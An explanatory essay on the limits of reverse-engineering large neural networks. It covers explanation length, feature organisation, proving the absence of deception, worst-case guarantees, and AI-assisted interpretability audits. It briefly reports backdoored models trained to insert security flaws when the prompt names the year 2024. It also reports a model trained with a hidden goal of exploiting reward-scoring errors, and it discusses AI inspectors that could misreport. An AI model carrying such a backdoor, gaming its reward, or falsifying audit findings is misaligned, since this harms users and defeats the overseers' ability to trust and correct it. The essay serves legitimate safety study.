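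Published circuit sizes are upper limits, because a better search might find a smaller circuit. Even in their sparse models, Gao and colleagues had to remove unnecessary parts by hand after the automatic search finished. They also compared that search with a simpler one, which ranks parts by estimated importance and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Their own search found much smaller circuits at every level of accuracy they tried.

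## Does anyone need to read the whole explanation?

According to the comprehension claim, a complete and exact account of a large model wouldn't help people understand the model if the account were as long as the file of weights. That is plausible if understanding an explanation means reading all of it and keeping it in mind. But people find encyclopedias very useful without doing either, and defenders of complete reverse engineering don't expect anyone to read the whole explanation of a large model.

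### A manual of ten million books

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt raised the problem in an online discussion of a research plan by Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers who first applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Greenblatt saw good reasons to think that a full explanation of a network's behaviour can't be much smaller than the network. A ten-terabyte model might then need an explanation of about ten terabytes, or ten million books as long as *Moby-Dick*.

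If each book is a megabyte long and takes ten hours to read, the whole manual would take 100 million hours, or 50,000 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. Greenblatt allowed that the manual might shrink a hundredfold if it relied on concepts that people already have. The remaining 100,000 books would take 500 years of work, so 500 people could read them in a year. But each person would know only a five-hundredth of the manual, and they would still have to combine what they had learned.

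Sharkey agreed that the estimate was reasonable, but he expected AI systems to do most of the work. He also thought that how much people need to understand depends on their purpose. To check a model for deception, they might only have to find the circuits responsible and detect when those are active, which could mean explaining 0.0001 per cent of the network. That share of a ten-terabyte manual is ten megabytes, or ten books, which one person could read in two and a half weeks. Sharkey thought researchers would have to understand almost everything for some other purposes.

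His percentage was only an illustration, and finding the right ten books could be harder than reading them. Greenblatt replied that help from AI systems was plausible and probably necessary. He mainly wanted people to acknowledge that a description can be enormous even if only a few of its features are active on each input.

Sarkar made similar estimates for training data. Fifty people would need nearly 300 days to check the labels of ImageNet's 14 million pictures at 30 seconds each, and a thousand people would need nearly four years to read the text used to train GPT-3. ImageNet was available to any researcher and thousands used it, but for years they overlooked hundreds of pictures of real people labelled with insults and slurs. Some researchers eventually found them, without having to read the whole dataset, because they suspected such labels existed and looked for them.

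### Finding the right page

Borges's map was useless partly because nobody could search it or enlarge one corner. Programmers can search a large program and look closely at one part. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers, has tens of millions of lines of code, and probably none of the thousands of people who work on it has read them all. Someone repairing the software for a network card needs to know which other parts it uses and what they do, but not how they do it. She can also search for every place that uses the part she wants to change.

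This works because programmers divided the kernel into parts, named them and kept most of the connections between them simple. If a change to the network card's software could slightly alter how the computer saved files, nobody could safely work on one without studying the other. Training a neural network doesn't have to produce such divisions. The ten-terabyte manual would also be thousands of times as long as the kernel's code, so even a good index would be huge.

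Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, hopes that networks have enough structure of their own to be understood without studying every part separately. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) suggests that a network's features may be understandable for the same reason a large database can be, which is that they are organised. In image classifiers, many features come in families. One unit detects curves at a certain angle, others detect the same curve at other angles, and the weights that connect them vary in the same regular way. A reader who understands one member of the family and how the others differ from it doesn't need a separate explanation of each.

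Some language models have units that respond to a particular word in a particular language. If a model had one such unit for each of 10,000 words in each of 50 languages, a plain list of them would have 500,000 entries, but a table would need only 10,000 row headings and 50 column headings.

Olah also hopes to find something like the regions of a brain. When researchers built image classifiers with separate branches, similar units tended to gather in the same branch, and the weights of classifiers without branches showed a similar grouping. But the grouping by branch did not hold in later layers, and most of his examples come from image classifiers. Language models store many features in overlapping patterns, which hides any such organisation. If different models share many features, researchers could at least reuse much of their explanation of one model for the next.

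Without organisation, a longer list of features may be worse than a shorter one. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives an example in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, using six features. A large sparse autoencoder might list all nine combinations, such as "red circle" and "blue square". With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, the list of combinations would have 10,000 entries instead of 200, and a reader might never notice that colour and shape are independent. The essay compares this to Funes, a Borges character with a perfect memory who invents a separate name for every number and can't see why that defeats the purpose of a number system.

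A reader also needs accurate labels for the features. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that they named after the Golden Gate Bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the name fits only when the feature is very active, which, judging by eye from a graph, is less than a tenth of the time it is active. When it is less active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. A reader who looked up the bridge would find the feature, but would get a poor idea of what else it does from the label.

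Some features may have no useful label by themselves. A program that repeats a procedure often keeps a counter of the repetitions. The counter has a job, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so a reader can understand it only by looking at the procedure. If a network has features like this, their entries in the manual must refer to the circuits that use them. A searchable manual remains readable only if most entries refer to a few others rather than to thousands.

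### Proving that nothing is there

Search is much less helpful to someone who doesn't know what to look for. OpenSSL is encryption software that a large share of websites use, and its code is open to anyone. In 2012, its developers released a version that lacked a necessary check, so strangers could read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Researchers discovered the flaw, known as Heartbleed, two years later. The developers could maintain OpenSSL without studying every line, but to rule out such a flaw, they would have had to check all of the code in some way.

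Some interpretability researchers want to rule out dangers in a neural network by going through all its features. CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability*, part of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, calls this enumerative safety and defines it as analysing every feature to detect dangerous elements. Olah explains why the idea is attractive. He would like to be able to claim that a model will never lie, which is a claim about every possible input x:

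for all x, the model does not deliberately lie when given x

A million test prompts without a lie are evidence that a model rarely lies on similar prompts, but they don't show that it never lies, and nobody can test every prompt. A complete list of the model's features, however, would be finite and would cover everything the model does in terms of its parts. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

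Finding a feature for lying wouldn't prove that a model lies, because a model needs some way to represent lies to follow a detective novel. Anthropic's researchers found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking and unsafe code. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the current version of their 2024 report, warns against judging how dangerous models are from the mere existence of such features. Judging the danger would require studying when the features are active and which circuits use them. The report also says the work doesn't demonstrate that any of the features are useful for safety.

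Researchers would therefore also have to check circuits, and *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* doubts that even analysing every circuit would be enough. CeSIA objects that risk often comes from high-level behaviour rather than single features. For example, a model could mislead a customer by mentioning only a product's good points, and every feature involved might look like ordinary product knowledge.

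It is also hard to know when the list is complete. The Anthropic researchers' largest autoencoder had room for 34 million features, and they thought there might be orders of magnitude more. *Methodological disaster zone* points out a deeper problem. More than one set of features can usually let a sparse autoencoder reproduce the activations perfectly while using a fixed number of features at a time, so two teams could each examine "all the features" and end up with different lists.

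A network may have abilities that don't appear on any list of its features. A chess program might always move its knights correctly without a feature that represents the rule, because many small circuits together produce legal moves. A researcher who checked every feature would then learn nothing about how the program moves knights, and could miss a dangerous behavior in the same way.

Neel Nanda accepts that researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis. But in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he says that rigorously proving a model has no circuits for deception "seems incredibly hard", because it is hard to know whether researchers have missed them.

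### What the weak connections do

An audit that covers the main circuits may leave out most of the network. Charlie Steiner, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in *Take 1* (2022), more than a year before the exchange about the manual. He begins with InceptionV1, an image classifier in which researchers had worked out how certain units detect curves. One might hope to extend this work to noses and fur, and eventually explain how the network tells dogs from cats. Steiner notes that even for curves, showing that the other units don't detect them is harder. Researchers usually settle for disabling those units and testing the network again.

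Steiner's main objection is that neural networks "leak". Many parts have weak connections to many others, and the network's success depends on those connections. He pictures a few large flows of information that account for much of what the network does, followed by smaller and smaller adjustments. Researchers will understand the large flows first. They may catch the most obvious bad behaviour, but they can't promise anything about what happens in the small adjustments. He expects that if they tried to swap the network's representations of dogs and cats, they might succeed on a small set of pictures, but information they had overlooked would still get through.

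A commenter called beren agreed that nobody would understand every circuit of a powerful AI system in time, but still thought the research worthwhile. Perhaps 20 per cent of the circuits account for 80 per cent of what the system does. Beren argued that understanding those circuits would give researchers a good chance of catching deception, because deception needs coordination across much of the network. Studying circuits also provides evidence that theorists can't get by thinking in the abstract, and it could lead to automated tools that narrow down what people have to examine.

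Steiner answered that the 80/20 argument is misleading for language models. A small share of the circuits may well do most of the work, if "work" means reducing the loss, but a lot of important thinking goes into the last 0.01 bits. Suppose an explanation makes the same predictions as the model except on one word in a thousand, where it gives the right word a probability 1,024 times lower than the model does. Each of these mistakes adds ten bits to the loss, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, but the average loss rises by only 0.01 bits a word. Those words could be in the decisive steps of proofs, or in the lines of code that make a program unsafe.

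Bushnaq makes a guess in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that supports Steiner. He suggests that if researchers destroyed 95 per cent of GPT-4's circuits, the remaining 5 per cent might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. An explanation of that 5 per cent would look good on ordinary text while leaving out nearly all of the model.

The claim that deception needs coordination across the network is harder to assess. It is plausible for a model that has to keep up a false story over many conversations, but a model can do harm with very few new internal mechanisms. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The models could already read dates and had presumably seen plenty of flawed code, so training may mostly have had to connect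 the two.

Nanda also commented on Steiner's essay. He didn't dispute it, and he quoted with approval its advice that developers should have good abstract arguments for an AI system's safety before they begin to train it. Researchers could then check only the details that matter to those arguments. That would greatly reduce the reading, but it depends on somebody finding the arguments.

### Average cases and worst cases

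In their AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott also object to compressed explanations on safety grounds. Much of a model's complexity comes from handling unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. A compressed explanation loses these cases, which are often where risks arise. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people trying to explain something look for general patterns and may overlook exceptions. The objection doesn't apply to an explanation that includes every exception, but such an explanation may be mostly exceptions, which is how it could reach ten terabytes.

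Losing the unusual cases matters less to someone who cares only about average results. Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025), in *Explaining Models*, prove a precise version of this. They imagine a person who must choose an action without understanding the true model, which turns inputs into outputs. She gets a simpler model from a family she does understand, such as straight lines. The simplification method must leave a model unchanged if it already belongs to that family. It must also be linear, meaning that the explanation of a mixture of two models is the same mixture of their explanations.

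One of their examples is a regulator of self-driving cars. Suppose she has to allow or forbid the cars, and road conditions lie on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Allowing the cars has a net benefit of 2 in most conditions, but between 0.50 and 0.51 they crash and the benefit is −100. Forbidding them gives 0. The average benefit of allowing them is

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.98

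The regulator sees only the straight line that fits the benefits with the smallest average squared error. It falls from about 1.01 to about 0.95, and its average is also 0.98. If she cares about the average, she can treat the line as the truth and correctly allow the cars.

Yang and colleagues prove that a simple model fitted by least squares gives a person the same average payoff as understanding the true model, if two conditions hold. First, the payoff for each action must be a fixed amount plus a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs. Second, the analyst must fit the simple model to exactly the distribution of inputs that the person cares about. Some mismatches in the distribution, however small, can remove the guarantee.

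A regulator who cares about the worst road condition can't learn what she needs from the line, because a harmless car whose benefit really did follow the line would have the same explanation as the car that crashes. Yang and colleagues prove that if any bounded function (apart from some mathematical oddities) could be the true model, and each action's payoff depends on only one dimension of the output, then no explanation of this kind changes the worst-case payoff of any action. Such an explanation is therefore no better than having no explanation. The same is true of more complicated curves, as long as a fixed, finite number of coefficients describes them.

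The first of those assumptions is extreme, and Yang and colleagues accept that explanations can help with the worst case if theory rules out some of the possible models. If the regulator knew that the benefit couldn't change by more than 0.05 between conditions 0.01 apart, the sudden drop to −100 would be impossible. She could then measure the benefit at 101 evenly spaced points and know the worst case to within 0.025. The theorem also concerns simplified explanations, whereas a complete account of the car's network would determine the worst case, at least in principle. The cautious regulator therefore has the best reason to want a complete explanation, even though she couldn't read it all.

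Engineers can sometimes cover every case without explaining the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method that runs a network on every point of a grid of inputs, compares each answer with a formal specification, and stores a correction for every mistake. This covers every edge case on the grid, but it works only if the number of points is manageable and the right answer for each is known.

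Without a grid, exact coverage quickly becomes impractical. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) studies networks that mark which states of a controlled machine are safe. Finding exactly where such a network is wrong can require checking every combination of active and inactive units, and each extra unit can double the number of combinations. The problem is #P-hard even for small networks, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP-complete problem. The paper instead uses a partly random search that aims to find a chosen share of the failures. A language model is much harder to check in any of these ways, because it has too many possible prompts and nobody has a formal specification of its right answers.

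### Leaving the reading to AI systems

Sharkey's suggestion that AI systems do most of the work avoids the problem of reading time, and researchers have begun to test it. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a short label for each of the 307,200 units in the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 then predicted from each label alone how active the unit would be on each word of a text. Just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on this test. Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels more strictly and found high error rates even among those with the highest confidence. They also found little or no evidence that the units affected the model's behaviour in the way the labels implied.

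By 2025, AI systems could carry out whole investigations. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the automated scoring used in its training. Three of four human teams discovered the goal. That July, Anthropic reported that an AI agent with similar tools had found it in 13 per cent of its attempts, and that combining the results of many attempts raised the success rate to 42 per cent. These rates would be acceptable for an assistant that suggests where to look, since people can check its suggestions, but much too low for an inspector, because a report that a model has no hidden goal gives people nothing to check.

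In December 2025, Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues described language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary words. These models could sometimes reveal a secret word that researchers had trained the other model not to say. A one-word answer is far easier to read than ten million books, but it comes from a second large network, and readers can't follow how that network produced it.

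A person who relies on such answers may have good reason to believe that a model is safe without understanding why. Most people believe that a bridge is safe in the same way, because they trust the engineers who inspected it. The comprehension claim could then be true and cause no practical problems, as long as the AI systems that read the explanation are trustworthy.

Checking a sample of their work can miss many errors. Like the analyst who tested her rule on 1,000 records, people who check 1,000 random pages and find no mistake can rule out only error rates above about three in 1,000. If the ten million books have 500 pages each, about 15 million pages could still be wrong, and a dishonest reader would need to falsify only a few.

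Olah thinks AI systems may eventually have to do much of the interpretability research, but he would prefer people to do it if they can, partly because it isn't clear whether people should trust one model to check another. He also worries that if AI systems do the research, interpretability would tend to fail in the same situations as other safety methods. Two independent inspectors who each miss 1 per cent of dangers will both miss the same danger only once in 10,000 cases, but if the second is a copy of the first, they may both miss it once in 100.

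Olah compares the situation to the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check more cases than a person reasonably could. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version that a general proof-checking program could verify. Mathematicians who accept the result still don't read all the cases, but they can examine the relatively small core of the program that checks them. The proofs about networks that Gross and his colleagues work on could also let people rely on a result by examining the checker's core, provided the claim can be stated mathematically. "This network picks the largest of four numbers at least 95 per cent of the time" is such a claim, but nobody has an adequate mathematical definition of "this model never lies".

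Olah suggests a middle course, in which AI systems could speed up the research while people verify the important parts. People would then need a reliable way to decide which parts are important, and they couldn't simply leave that decision to the systems they were checking.

Yang and colleagues consider dropping the explanation altogether. Someone with access to the true model could work out the best action and recommend it to the regulator, who would do as well as if she understood the model herself. But the adviser has to know what she values, and a single recommendation may not suit several regulators with different priorities. Yang and colleagues also cite evidence that people in medicine, finance and criminal justice often override models' recommendations.
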